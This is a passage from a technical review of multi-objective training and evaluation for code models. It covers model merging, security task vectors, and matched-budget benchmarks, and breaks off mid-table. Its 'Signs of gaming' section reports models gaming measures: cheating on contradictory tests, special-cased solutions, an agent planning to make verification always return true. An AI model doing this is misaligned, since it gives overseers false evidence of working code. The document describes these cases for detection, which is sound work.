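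With ordinary software, timing would also be noisy. If noise raised the speed score of an exact copy of Program A from 0.95 to 0.97, the copy would appear to add 0.006 to the hypervolume. In a group of copies, GRPO would scale up such differences into full-sized advantages. A trainer could avoid this by giving no credit for additions smaller than the measurement error.

### How the cost grows

MGDA and CAGrad normally compute a separate gradient for every attribute, each with its own backward pass, and then take the dot product of every pair of gradients. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that the extra work of calculating the weights that combine the gradients was negligible with four attributes, but it grows with the square of the number of attributes. Memory can be a bigger problem, because one full gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB at two bytes per number, so storing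 four takes 56 GB.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* describes such methods as too computationally demanding for large models and replaces the search over gradients with PAMA, a simple formula based on rewards. Neither of the two small models discussed above learned when trained with PAMA. Liu and colleagues suggest computing separate gradients for only a random subset of objectives at each step, which preserves CAGrad's convergence guarantee.

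Adding objectives quickly increases the compute needed to cover the front, because a weight sweep needs many more training runs. The simplest exact way to compute hypervolume divides the score space into boxes at every program's scores and checks each box. Better algorithms exist, but their running time also rises steeply as objectives are added.

| Attributes | Backward passes per update | Products of gradients, including squares | Sets of weights in steps of 0.1 | Boxes to check for 10 programs |
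|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 66 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 1,001 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 92,378 | 10 billion |

A trainer can keep these numbers down by using gates for correctness and security, which leaves only speed and readability to trade off in the customer search.

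## Adjusting the trade-off after training

Different software needs different balances of speed, readability and safety. A throwaway prototype doesn't have to be very readable, but a shared library does, because many programmers will read and change it. A payment service needs fast responses and strict security. Training a separate model for each balance takes a lot of compute. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one reinforcement learning run for a 32-billion-parameter model took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, or roughly 11,000 GPU-hours.

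Developers can offer several balances of speed, readability and safety without training a separate model for each. They can train one model that takes the desired weight for each objective as input, or average the parameters of models trained on different rewards. The software around the model can also sample several programs for each request and pick one that fits the user's priorities.

### Giving the model the weights as input

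Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *COS-DPO*, use DPO to train one model for every set of weights at once. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a random set of weights, such as 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on readability.
2. Give the model these weights along with the prompt.
3. Compute a DPO loss for each attribute, multiply each loss by its weight and add the results.
4. Update the model to lower the total.

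The training loss is therefore an average over the possible weights $w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\text{DPO}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w)\big)\Big].$$

A language model takes tokens as input rather than lists of numbers, so Ren and colleagues add a small network that uses the objective weights to adjust eight trainable vectors. These vectors go in front of the prompt.

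When labels conflict, such as A over C on speed and C over A on readability, ordinary DPO loss weighting fixes one compromise during training. A model that takes the weights as input can learn a different compromise for each setting. Gradual adjustment may still be difficult, because small changes in weight have large effects when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Ren and colleagues used for their language models, training to the minimum of the loss would multiply the odds of A against C by 1/58 at a speed weight of 0.4 and by 58 at 0.6.

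A second adjustment can soften the switch. Ren and colleagues prove that a model trained with penalty $\beta$ also gives the solution for any other penalty $c\beta$:

$$\log \pi_{c\beta}(y \mid x,w) = \Big(1-\frac{1}{c}\Big)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{c}\log \pi_{\beta}(y \mid x,w) + \text{constant}.$$

With $c = 10$, the factor of 58 becomes 1.5. However, both models have to run for every token, and combining their predictions one token at a time only approximates the formula for whole programs. Ren and colleagues tested this adjustment on search ranking, not on a language model.

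For chat safety, they compared one run of their method with 11 separate runs at different weights. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the two approaches had almost the same hypervolume (0.1689 and 0.1687), but the single run took 2.4 hours and the separate runs took 26. They calculated hypervolume from the loss on held-out preference data, so it doesn't measure how much the model's answers changed with the weights.

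Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning and write the weights into the prompt as percentages. For code, a prompt might begin "Be 70% fast, 30% readable". They found that the way weights were randomly drawn during training affected the results. Of three fixed ways of drawing them, favouring near-equal weights was the best for trading harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for trading humour against helpfulness.

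MAESTRO changes the distribution of objective weights during training. In each round, it scores responses under many weights and shifts the distribution towards those that yield low rewards. It then updates the model on prompts paired with weights drawn from the new distribution.

A model can earn a low reward even when it is doing well, because the best achievable reward depends on the weights. In the customer search, the best secure program earns 0.95 when all the weight is on speed, but only 0.625 when speed and readability have equal weights. MAESTRO would keep concentrating on equal weights even if the model already wrote the best program for every setting. A better target would be the gap between the model's reward and the best achievable one, but finding that maximum takes extra training runs.

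MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume in all three of Lee and colleagues' two-objective comparisons, which covered chat and summarisation. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on one chat task took 8.95 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the time needed to train separate models. After training on one pair of objectives, the model also responded to percentage weights on another pair, and its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's on the same prompts.

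If the control adjusts the weights in a weighted sum, no setting gives program B the highest score. A trainer who wants the middle setting to produce balanced programs should instead score each program by its largest weighted shortfall.

### Averaging the parameters of several models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training one model per reward and then averaging the models' parameters:

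1. Start from a single fine-tuned model and make one copy for each attribute.
2. Train each copy with reinforcement learning on its own attribute's reward.
3. Choose weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, and compute $\theta_\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$.
4. Try several sets of weights on validation tasks and keep the one that the user likes best.

Only step 2 requires training, so two attributes need two training runs, no matter how many balances the trainer later tries. The merged model is the same size as each of the originals and runs just as fast.

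It isn't obvious that this should work, because a neural network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on a condition called linear mode connectivity. For every reward $R_k$, the merged model must do at least as well as the weighted average of the separate models:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

The right-hand side is also the average score from choosing one of the models at random for each request. If one model always wrote A and the other always wrote C, an equal merge would have to score at least 0.625 on both speed and readability to meet the condition. The condition tends to hold when the models share a starting point and training hasn't moved them far from it, but it generally fails for models trained from scratch.

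In tests on LLaMA-7B, with tasks such as summarisation and question answering, the merged models achieved trade-offs similar to those of models trained separately with weighted rewards. The separately trained models did slightly better on one summarisation task, and the merged models on another.

*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) searched for good merge settings by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next merge to test. This beat random search in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the gain was small when there was only one number to choose, as in a simple average of two models, where a trainer can just try a range of values. The merged models combined skills in following instructions, mathematics and programming, so the study provides little evidence about trading one quality of a program against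 another.

### Adding and subtracting security

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, applied similar arithmetic to code security. A task vector is the difference between a model's parameters after and before training on some behaviour. Their method, SecVecCoder, uses 803 pairs of secure and vulnerable programs to train two versions of a model. One learns to prefer the secure programs and the other learns to prefer the vulnerable ones. The final model is

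$$\theta = \theta_{\text{sec}} - s\,(\theta_{\text{vul}} - \theta_{\text{base}}),$$

where $s$ sets how strongly to subtract the insecure behaviour. At $s = 0$, this is simply the secure version.

The training method affects what the subtraction removes. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, the secure and vulnerable task vectors pointed in similar directions, probably because both had learned the general style of the training programs. Subtracting one would therefore undo some useful learning. With localised preference optimisation, which focuses on the tokens that differ, the vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions for four of the six models and were almost unrelated for the other two.

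With $s = 1.5$, the share of programs that both worked and passed the security check rose for all six models. The gains ranged from 2.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to 36.0 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which went from 60.0% to 96.0%. Generation time barely changed. But setting $s$ too high made the code less likely to work.

The main benchmark had only 17 tasks, so a change on one task could move the result by almost 6 points. Wang and colleagues also chose the value 1.5 after comparing results on those same tasks. Results on 12 further tasks are fairer evidence, because these tasks involved types of weakness absent from the training pairs. All six models still improved on them, by 2.0 to 39.1 points.

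### A frontier between correct and fast code

Zheng and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on merging models to adjust correctness and speed. They trained models on programming-contest problems with the reward

$$R_k(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes every test with an input shorter than } 10^k \text{ characters,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The experiments used values of $k$ from 2 to 6, plus a version with every test. A slow program can pass when the inputs are short, but longer inputs require an efficient algorithm. All runs at a given model size and setting started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same problems.

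The researchers then ran every model on the full tests of LiveCodeBench. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model after 6,000 updates, averaged over three runs:

| Tests used in training | Out of time or memory, hard problems (%) | Wrong answer or crash, hard problems (%) | Solved, all problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs under 1,000 characters | 17.3 | 37.5 | 61.7 |
| All | 8.7 | 49.0 | 61.6 |

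Stricter tests halved the failures from code that was too slow or used too much memory, but wrong answers and crashes rose by a similar amount. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly the same across all six versions. Zheng and colleagues call this trade-off between the two kinds of failure a correctness–efficiency frontier.

A program that runs out of time might also contain a bug, which would make the trade-off look larger than it is. The researchers therefore reran the slow programs with 100 times the time limit, and 16% to 40% of them passed every test. A language model judged most of the unresolved cases. Between 5% and 32% of the original time and memory failures turned out to be incorrect programs, but the trade-off remained after the researchers counted them as correctness failures.

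Two problems show how the training changes a model's behaviour. One is to find where a set of falling bars will come to rest. Both models first tried a single-pass method that gave wrong answers. The model trained on short inputs then switched to simulating the fall step by step, which was fast enough, and solved the problem in all five attempts. The model trained on every test kept revising the single-pass method and failed all five times. The other problem is to find the largest palindrome of a given length that is divisible by a given digit. The model trained on short inputs submitted slow searches that ran out of time in all five attempts, while the model trained on every test succeeded once.

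### Moving along the frontier and past its ends

Zheng and colleagues next merged the model trained on short inputs, $\theta_{\text{low}}$, with the one trained on all the tests, $\theta_{\text{high}}$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{high}}.$$

Values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models, and values outside that range extrapolate beyond one of them. If a parameter is 0.20 in the first model and 0.24 in the second, it becomes 0.22 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.26 at $\alpha = 1.5$.

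Interpolation reproduced the trade-offs that had otherwise required six training runs. Extrapolation extended these trade-offs in both directions. With $\alpha$ above 1, the models ran out of time or memory less often than any trained model but gave more wrong answers, and below 0 the reverse happened. For the 32-billion-parameter model with access to a Python tool, the share of problems solved stayed nearly constant for $\alpha$ between −0.5 and 1.5. Outside that range, it fell because the model often used up its token limit without producing a readable answer. The 7-billion-parameter model had a narrower stable range, and unreadable answers became its main problem below −1.

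To test whether correct programs also became faster, the researchers compared $\theta_{\text{high}}$ with the extrapolated model at $\alpha = 2$. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both solved, the extrapolated model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.27. On problems where $\theta_{\text{high}}$ took more than a second, the figure was 1.30. The second figure probably overstates the gain, because selecting problems on which one model was slow favours the other. The value $\alpha = 2$ is also outside the stable range, so a user who chose it would get faster programs but fewer solved problems.

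### What the frontier says about conflict

This conflict between correctness and speed comes mostly from the models' limited ability. A contest problem has solutions that are both correct and fast enough, and these earn the full reward under every version of the tests, so a good enough programmer would not have to sacrifice either goal. The results fit this explanation, since the 32-billion-parameter model showed the trade-off only on hard problems, while the 7-billion-parameter model also showed it on medium ones. A trainer can therefore use the strict tests on easier tasks without giving up correctness, and should be able to do the same on harder tasks with a stronger model.

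A frontier of this kind also depends on the training method. Zheng and colleagues gave partial credit for passing the shorter tests, but the resulting models were on the same frontier. The partial credit was the average of the six pass/fail rewards, so it added no new information. They had more success when they showed the model its failed programs with a summary of the test results and trained it to fix them. This reduced both kinds of failure for the 32-billion-parameter model without tools. It solved 62.6% of all problems, versus 61.2% for a version that made extra attempts. The gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent.

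Later work suggests that a better reward can make code faster with little or no loss of correctness. The gated rewards that Chambon and colleagues tested did this for the same 32-billion-parameter model. *RLPF* (2026) reports that a model trained only for correctness passed the checks on 50.0% of tasks, and that about 63% of its correct programs ran faster than the baseline. Adding a reward for performance raised that share to about 85%, with similar correctness.

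These results don't prove that gated rewards would remove the frontier Zheng and colleagues found, because the two studies treat timeouts differently. Zheng and colleagues count every timeout as an unsolved problem, while Chambon and colleagues don't count timeouts on the large speed tests as correctness failures. But the later results do show that rewarding speed directly can achieve more than making the tests stricter. It therefore makes sense to improve the reward before building a dial, since a dial only lets users choose among the trade-offs that training has made available.

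### Choosing among samples at the time of use

The remaining approach requires no further training. For each request, the system samples several programs and discards any that fail the tests or the security check. It then scores the rest for speed and readability and returns the one that best fits the user's priorities.

If the model wrote all five customer-search programs, the security check would remove E. A user who cares most about speed would get A, and one who cares most about readability would get C. The system could also rank each program by the lower of its two scores, which would return B. Users can change their priorities with every request, and the scores come from the actual program instead of the model's average behaviour.

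The drawback of selection is the computation needed to write and check every sample. Selection also can't return a program that the model never writes, and it will often miss one that the model rarely writes.

A good scorer matters most when the user sees only one program. *SecCodePRM* (2026) introduces a model that scores code security and tests it by ranking samples from Qwen2.5-Coder models. The model's top choice was secure more often than a random choice, which was secure about 75% of the time. The model also beat a general-purpose scorer when each suggested one program, but that advantage disappeared with three suggestions, and with five the general-purpose scorer did slightly better.

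Sampling from several merged models can add variety. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, 47.2% of hard problems were solvable at some values of $\alpha$ but not others. The researchers also sampled 250 programs per problem and used the public tests to filter them down to a single submission. A pool of five merged models solved about two percentage points more than the best single model, but the researchers had picked the pool using the same problems. On newer problems, a pool chosen in advance helped only with many samples and many submissions.

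A system can also influence the choice of each token while the model writes. Lee and colleagues describe multi-objective decoding, which runs a separate model for each objective and combines their predictions. CoSec does something similar for code with a smaller security model, but *DeepGuard* (2026) found that CoSec made generation two to three times slower. DeepGuard avoids most of the delay by calculating one security adjustment from the prompt and reusing it for every token.

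### What each approach costs and where it has worked

| Approach | Training needed | Cost when used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as input | One run | A few extra tokens | Chat, summarisation and search ranking |
| Averaging parameters | Usually one run per attribute | None, but each balance is a separate model | Correctness against speed in code, security in code, and chat |
| Mixing predictions | Usually one run per attribute | Every model runs for each token | Security in code, and chat |
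| Choosing among samples | None for the code model | Writing and checking every sample | Correctness and security in code |

None of these studies tested a way to adjust the trade-off between speed and readability, which is the one a software team is most likely to want to control. Making it adjustable would be useful because developers on the same team may disagree about the right balance. A model that takes the preference weights as input looks most convenient for a service with many teams, because one copy can serve them all, but the evidence for parameter averaging is much stronger for code.

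### Keeping a minimum for security

Letting users adjust the trade-off is dangerous if security is one of the settings. In the customer search, program E, which is vulnerable to injection, scores highest if the user sets the security weight low enough. The user may only want faster code for a prototype, but a prototype can go into production with the same queries.

Lee and colleagues' chat examples show that setting an objective's weight to zero can remove protections. When a user asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model with equal weights listed some and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With no weight on harmlessness, it left out that advice.

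A trainer can keep security off the dial by using a gate in the reward:

$$R(x,y,w) = g(y)\,\big(w\,r_{\text{speed}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{readability}}\big),$$

where $g(y)$ is 1 for a program that passes the tests and the security check, and 0 otherwise. The user controls only $w$, and E earns nothing at any setting. If the weights are part of the prompt, the service should insert them itself, because a coding agent might otherwise pick up different ones from a file it reads.

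Because a gate doesn't rule out insecure programs, the trainer also needs to measure security at every available setting. A good average across settings could hide a bad result at one end. Extrapolated models need particular care. If one model's programs are secure 98% of the time and the other's 95%, extending the trend to $\alpha = 1.5$ gives 93.5%, and the true figure could be lower. After measuring, the trainer should limit the dial to the range that meets the minimum. In SecVecCoder's formula, $s = 0$ gives the secure version, so it is a convenient lower limit for the dial. The service can also check each finished program and reject any that fail, whatever balance the user chose.

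These limits work only while the provider controls how the model runs. Anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model or add the insecure task vector that Wang and colleagues subtract. An organisation that releases a model built this way should therefore keep the deliberately insecure version private.

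## Testing whether the trained model is better

A trainer with a finished model, or a whole range of settings for one, still has to find out whether it writes better programs than the model it started from. A fair test has six steps:

1. **Measure everything on the same programs.** Choose tasks that the model can't have seen in training, and score every program on correctness, speed, readability and security.
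2. **Report joint success.** Count the programs that pass the tests and are also secure.
3. **Use the measures held back from training.** A gain that appears only on the training measure may not be real.
4. **Match the computing budget.** Let the original model make as many attempts as the method under test.
5. **Repeat the runs.** Use different random seeds, and retrain the model at least once if the budget allows.
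6. **Plot the front with its uncertainty.** Show how far each model's position could move by chance.

The prompts should resemble what users will type. A prompt that asks for secure or readable code tests how well a model follows instructions and can hide what the model writes by default. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), which studies how the surrounding repository affects the security of generated code, tests models without telling them that a vulnerability exists.

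### Why separate averages mislead

Suppose 80% of a model's programs pass their tests and 80% are secure. The share that do both depends on how the failures overlap. For 100 programs:

| Overlap of the failures | Work and secure | Work, insecure | Secure, broken | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| As expected if unrelated | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Complete | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

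In general, if a share $f$ of programs work and a share $s$ are secure, the joint share $j$ satisfies

$$\max(0,\; f+s-1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(f, s).$$

Evaluators can find where a model falls in that range only by scoring both attributes on the same programs. The share of programs with both attributes has several names, including SecurePass@1 in *SEEK* (2026) and sec-pass@1 in Wang and colleagues' work on task vectors.

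The share of working programs that are secure, $j/f$, helps judge what is likely to reach users, but a model can raise it by solving fewer problems. A model that solves 10% of tasks, all securely, scores 100%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, found such a case. One method that acts during code generation scored highest among methods of its kind on this measure, but it often broke code that had worked before, and its joint success didn't change significantly.

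The trainer should also average speed and readability over the same tasks for every model, because a model that fails hard tasks may otherwise look faster. One solution is to compare models on the tasks that all of them solved. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which tests six leading models on 450 tasks, reports results for the 271 tasks where all six wrote working code. Those tasks are probably easier than the rest, so the trainer should also report results for the full set, with failed programs scoring zero.

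### The best-of-n baseline

Many methods for improving code call the model several times to plan, criticise or revise. Some of their benefit may come simply from having more attempts. The baseline for checking this is best-of-n, in which the original model writes n programs and a scorer picks one.

Training can improve a model's first attempt, so for a fair comparison the trainer should test the trained and original models with one attempt each, and again with n attempts each. Comparing one attempt by the trained model with n by the original shows whether training can replace repeated sampling. If training uses as much compute as 900,000 calls and lets a single call replace best-of-4, it saves three calls per request, and the savings equal the compute used for training after 300,000 requests.

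### Repeating runs and plotting the front

Results can vary a lot between runs of the same model. Kadam ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks that tests both function and security. With one attempt per task, the model's rate of passing both kinds of test was 71.0%, 73.9% and 79.6%. A trainer who ran two equally good models once each could easily see a difference of several points.

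Repeated runs show how much the result varies on the same tasks. A different set of tasks would change it too, so the trainer also needs an interval for that. Suppose two models each write one program for the same $n$ tasks. If only the first succeeds on $b$ tasks and only the second succeeds on $c$, the difference in their success rates and its standard error are

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

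The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Tasks where both models succeed or both fail add nothing to $b$ or $c$, so testing both models on the same tasks usually gives a narrower interval than testing them on different tasks.

The trainer can use the bootstrap to test how secure each model's place on the Pareto front is. This involves repeatedly drawing a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recalculating every model's scores, and counting how often each model is on the front. After a few thousand draws, a model that was on the front in 98% of them has a secure place, while one that was there in 55% may be no better than its neighbour. The same draws give an interval for the hypervolume. The trainer should choose a setting on one set of tasks and report its results on another, because luck usually contributes to the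 best score among many settings.

### What 628 studies measured

Researchers seldom test this thoroughly. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, which covers July 2021 to October 2026, 526 measured correctness but only 70 measured an attribute besides their target. Of the 124 studies of training methods, 114 measured correctness and 15 measured another attribute.

The studies gave 737 sets of results because some tested more than one technique. The target attribute improved in 561 of them. Correctness also improved in 257 of those 561, was unchanged, mixed or worse in 143, and was not reported in 161.

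### The matched-budget comparison

Kadam then ran ten techniques on the same benchmarks, with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls per task. The main comparison used Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models. Best-of-n discarded programs that failed the public tests, then picked the remaining program with the lowest weighted count of analyser warnings.

Three of the techniques were training methods, which Kadam applied only to the Gemma models:

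- Supervised fine-tuning used solutions that passed the tests and had no analyser warnings.
- DPO used pairs of passing solutions and preferred the one with fewer warnings.
- GRPO rewarded programs that passed the tests and had no warnings.

These results are for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. The judge, another language model, rates readability and maintainability from 1 to 5. The contest problems date from after the model's training.

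| Method | Calls | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating | Working and secure, CWEval (%) | New contest problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 26.5 | 3.74 | 49.5 | 27.7 |
| Prompt asking for quality | 4 | 24.7 | 4.03 | 58.9 | 28.1 |
| Revision using analyser warnings | 4 | 10.2 | 3.94 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 19.2 | 4.48 | 55.4 | 29.1 |
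| Fine-tuning | 4 | 16.7 | 4.54 | 53.7 | 27.3 |
| DPO | 4 | 15.1 | 4.51 | 54.8 | 28.0 |
| GRPO | 4 | 12.9 | 4.51 | 56.2 | 28.1 |

The 95% intervals for differences from best-of-4 are about ±2.2 warnings, ±0.11 rating points, ±7.4 percentage points on CWEval and ±6.3 percentage points on the contests. All three training methods therefore clearly reduced warnings, but none clearly improved any other measure.

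Prompting often did worse than best-of-4. Kadam compared each technique with best-of-4 on four measures not used in the ranking: code complexity, the judge's rating and joint success on two security benchmarks. Each prompt was tested on all four models, giving 16 comparisons. The prompt asking for quality was clearly better in none and clearly worse in nine. Asking the model to plan first was clearly better in three and clearly worse in eight. Each training method was tested on two models, giving eight comparisons. Fine-tuning and GRPO were each clearly better in one and worse in none, while DPO was better in none and worse in one.

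The single-call results show more benefit from training. On the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, GRPO raised joint success on CWEval from 49.5% to 63.2%, fine-tuning to 59.6% and DPO to 56.2%. The GRPO and fine-tuning gains are larger than the interval. On the other Gemma model, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 6.9 points, all within the interval.

The measured effect of training also depended on the correctness test. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems with extra tests, the three trained versions of the larger Gemma model scored 8 to 11 points below the original model's single attempt. On the new contest problems, they were within half a point of it. HumanEval+ is old enough that its problems could be in the original model's training data, and further training may have weakened the model's recall of them. The original model also scored 96% on HumanEval+, so its score could fall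 much further than it could rise. Kadam's data can't separate these two explanations, but a trainer who used only HumanEval+ would have concluded that training had seriously harmed correctness.

Best-of-n is also an imperfect reference, because its scores can fall as samples are added. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 16, the larger Gemma model's score on HumanEval+ fell from 96.1% to 90.9%. Its joint success on CWEval rose to 55.4% with four samples, then fell to 46.7% with 16. The public tests are weak and programs with fewer warnings rank higher, so with more candidates, best-of-n may more often pick a minimal program that fails the hidden tests. A new method should therefore beat both best-of-n and a single attempt.

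### One win in 66

In a separate experiment, Kadam tested 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model, comparing each with best-of-n on the main measure of the attribute it targeted. Only CodeChain, which has a model revise its code in reusable modules, beat best-of-n by more than the 95% interval. Of the rest, 22 were clearly worse and 43 were not clearly better or worse. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about 1.7 wins like CodeChain's, so its result is weak evidence.

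That headline result is unfair to training, because best-of-n averaged 4.19 calls per task, while nine of the ten training methods used about one. A looser standard counts a technique as better if it scored higher on every measure of its target. By that standard, seven of the ten training methods beat a single attempt, three beat best-of-2 and none beat best-of-n at about four calls. Of the ten prompting methods, eight beat a single attempt, five beat best-of-2 and four beat best-of-n.

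The five methods that train for security did better than those counts suggest:

| Method | Calls | Working and secure, CWEval (%) | Flagged as insecure, CyberSecEval (%) | LiveCodeBench problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 47.9 | 32.6 | 69.9 |
| SafeCoder | 1.07 | 50.2 | 23.6 | 73.8 |
| REAL | 1 | 54.4 | 26.4 | 74.3 |
| SVEN | 1 | 55.0 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| PurpCode | 1 | 56.5 | 20.4 | 71.4 |
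| SecCoderX | 1 | 57.0 | 22.0 | 66.5 |
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 55.4 | 27.3 | 71.2 |
| Best-of-n | 4.19 | 57.1 | 26.6 | 73.4 |

REAL, PurpCode and SecCoderX improved joint success by more than the interval, and the last two nearly matched best-of-n with about a quarter of the calls. This is good evidence that security training can be useful, even though none of these methods beat best-of-n. SafeCoder cut the share of flagged programs by 9 points but raised joint success by only 2.4, well within the interval, so the detector's count isn't enough to judge whether a model is better.

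The results for methods aimed at speed and readability were less convincing. CodeDPO, which trains on preference pairs, cut normalised running time on the EffiBench benchmark from 2.64 to 1.98. But its score on EvalPerf, which counts processor instructions, fell from 79.4 to 77.1 (higher is better). MPCoder, which learns individual programmers' styles, scored lower on a style checker than a single attempt did.

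### Limits of the review

The review has one author, whose employer funded it. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts, judged most of the full texts and extracted the data. The author reviewed its decisions, and a colleague independently checked samples. The colleague disagreed with 21% of the extracted directions of effect, so the counts of improved and worsened results are approximate. The review leaves out 687 reports whose full text Kadam couldn't obtain.

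In the experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the models compared and also the main judge of readability. Its ratings broadly agreed with those from a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, and from several human raters, but the human raters were the author and colleagues.

Only 43 of the 66 techniques had public code, so many of the tested versions are re-implementations. Kadam could check 52 of the 66 against a published result, and 48 came within 5% of it. All 66 ran on one mid-sized model, and a method may work better on the model its inventors used. Kadam also changed the selection rule after seeing that it had picked no reinforcement learning methods. That change added PurpCode and SecCoderX, the two best security methods in the table.

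The experiments also leave this subject's main question mostly open. The GRPO reward combined tests with warnings about maintainability and security but had no term for speed, and no one varied the weights. A result inside the interval doesn't prove that two methods are equal, because with intervals of 5 to 8 points on CWEval, a real gain of 3 points would usually go undetected.

### Signs of gaming

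A model games a measure when it raises the score without improving the attribute. The clearest sign is a gain on the training measure that disappears on a different measure. The cases in this table come from Kadam's review and experiments.

| Sign | Documented case | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer analyser warnings, but people don't like the code | In a user study, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that satisfied the analyser CodeQL | Blind ratings by programmers |
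| High quality scores, but fewer working programs | Effectively empty output got a perfect score on a maintainability index | Joint success, and a count of very short programs |
| Known tests pass, but new ones fail | GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions | New random inputs, and a search for test values in the code |
| Less clock time, but no fewer instructions | All 22 speed techniques ran faster than a single attempt on EffiBench, but only 9 improved the instruction-count score | Time and instruction counts for the same programs, on new inputs |
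| No new security warnings, but missing protections | Adding an analyser check to repeated revisions raised the rate of hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8% | Exploit tests, and a review of deleted checks |

None of these signs proves gaming by itself. For example, EffiBench and EvalPerf use different tasks, so a technique could really help on one and not the other. Applying both benchmarks' measurements to the same programs rules out that explanation. Starting a fresh process for each run prevents a program from returning a stored answer.

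The judge rated analyser-guided revisions 0.17 to 0.54 points lower than best-of-4 on all four models, but higher than a single attempt on three of the four. The revisions probably did improve most models' code, but by much less than the 61% to 64% fall in maintainability warnings suggests.

Special-cased solutions are easier to recognise. For the customer search, one might look like this:

```python
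def find_customers(name):
    if name == "Smith":                  # the name used in the test
        return [(17, "Smith", "Leeds")]
    return []
```

This function passes a test that searches for Smith but is useless for any other name. It would also score well on speed, readability and security. To catch it, the trainer can fill a test database with random customers and compare the function's answers with those of Program C, which is slow but correct. Models can also tamper with the tests. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to make the verification function always return true. The test files should therefore be stored where the model can't edit them.

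Requiring correctness in the reward helps against empty programs like those in the early REAL run, but not against special-cased programs, which count as correct.

### Results on whole repositories

Most of these experiments used single functions. Real work usually involves changing a large codebase, where the model has to find existing safeguards and fit in with other people's code. Kadam also ran 13 current models as agents on benchmarks based on large codebases. SusVibes tests security, GSO and SWE-fficiency test speed, and FrontierCode tests correctness and code quality.

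| Model | SusVibes: works | SusVibes: secure | GSO: matches expert speedup | SWE-fficiency: share of expert speedup | FrontierCode: correct | FrontierCode: score including quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 56.5 | 21.2 | 53.9 | 59.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.2 | 50.1 | 17.8 | 51.2 | 56.5 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 47.7 | 19.5 | 51.7 | 54.5 | 46.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 84.5 | 44.5 | 16.3 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 40.5 |
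| Gemma 4 31B | 32.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 8.1 |

The gap between the first two columns is the minimum share of tasks with working but insecure code. For the first four models it is between 38 and 44 percentage points, so at least 40% of their working solutions were insecure, and ordinary tests would have accepted all of these. Insecure code is still common among the strongest models.

The rate depends heavily on the benchmark. Kadam cites 25.1% joint success for the strongest of six leading agents on a benchmark with 150 real vulnerabilities and 450 tasks, which matches the scenario and task counts in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Neither figure is a general rate of insecure code, but both leave plenty of room for improvement.

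The models' code was also much slower than the experts'. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the expert's speedup on about a fifth of GSO's tasks, but GSO is a noisy measure. When other researchers re-ran its official solutions on four types of machine, only 39 of 102 tasks met the benchmark's standards every time. SWE-fficiency was steadier, with 411 of 498 tasks doing so.

Including quality lowered scores less on FrontierCode, by between 5.7 and 7.6 points for the first four models. But testing one change at a time may miss problems that build up. In SlopCodeBench, agents repeatedly extend their own code. In the benchmark's original tests, the code's structure deteriorated in 77% of runs. Instructions about quality made the agents' initial code cleaner but didn't slow the deterioration. A readability test for a coding agent should therefore include a series of changes to the same project.

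### Choosing between two trained models

Suppose a team has trained two models, P and Q, and tests them on 400 new tasks similar to the customer search. Each model writes one program per task. The team uses exploit tests to measure security, and averages speed and readability over the 292 tasks where both models wrote working, secure code. These figures are illustrative.

| | P | Q |
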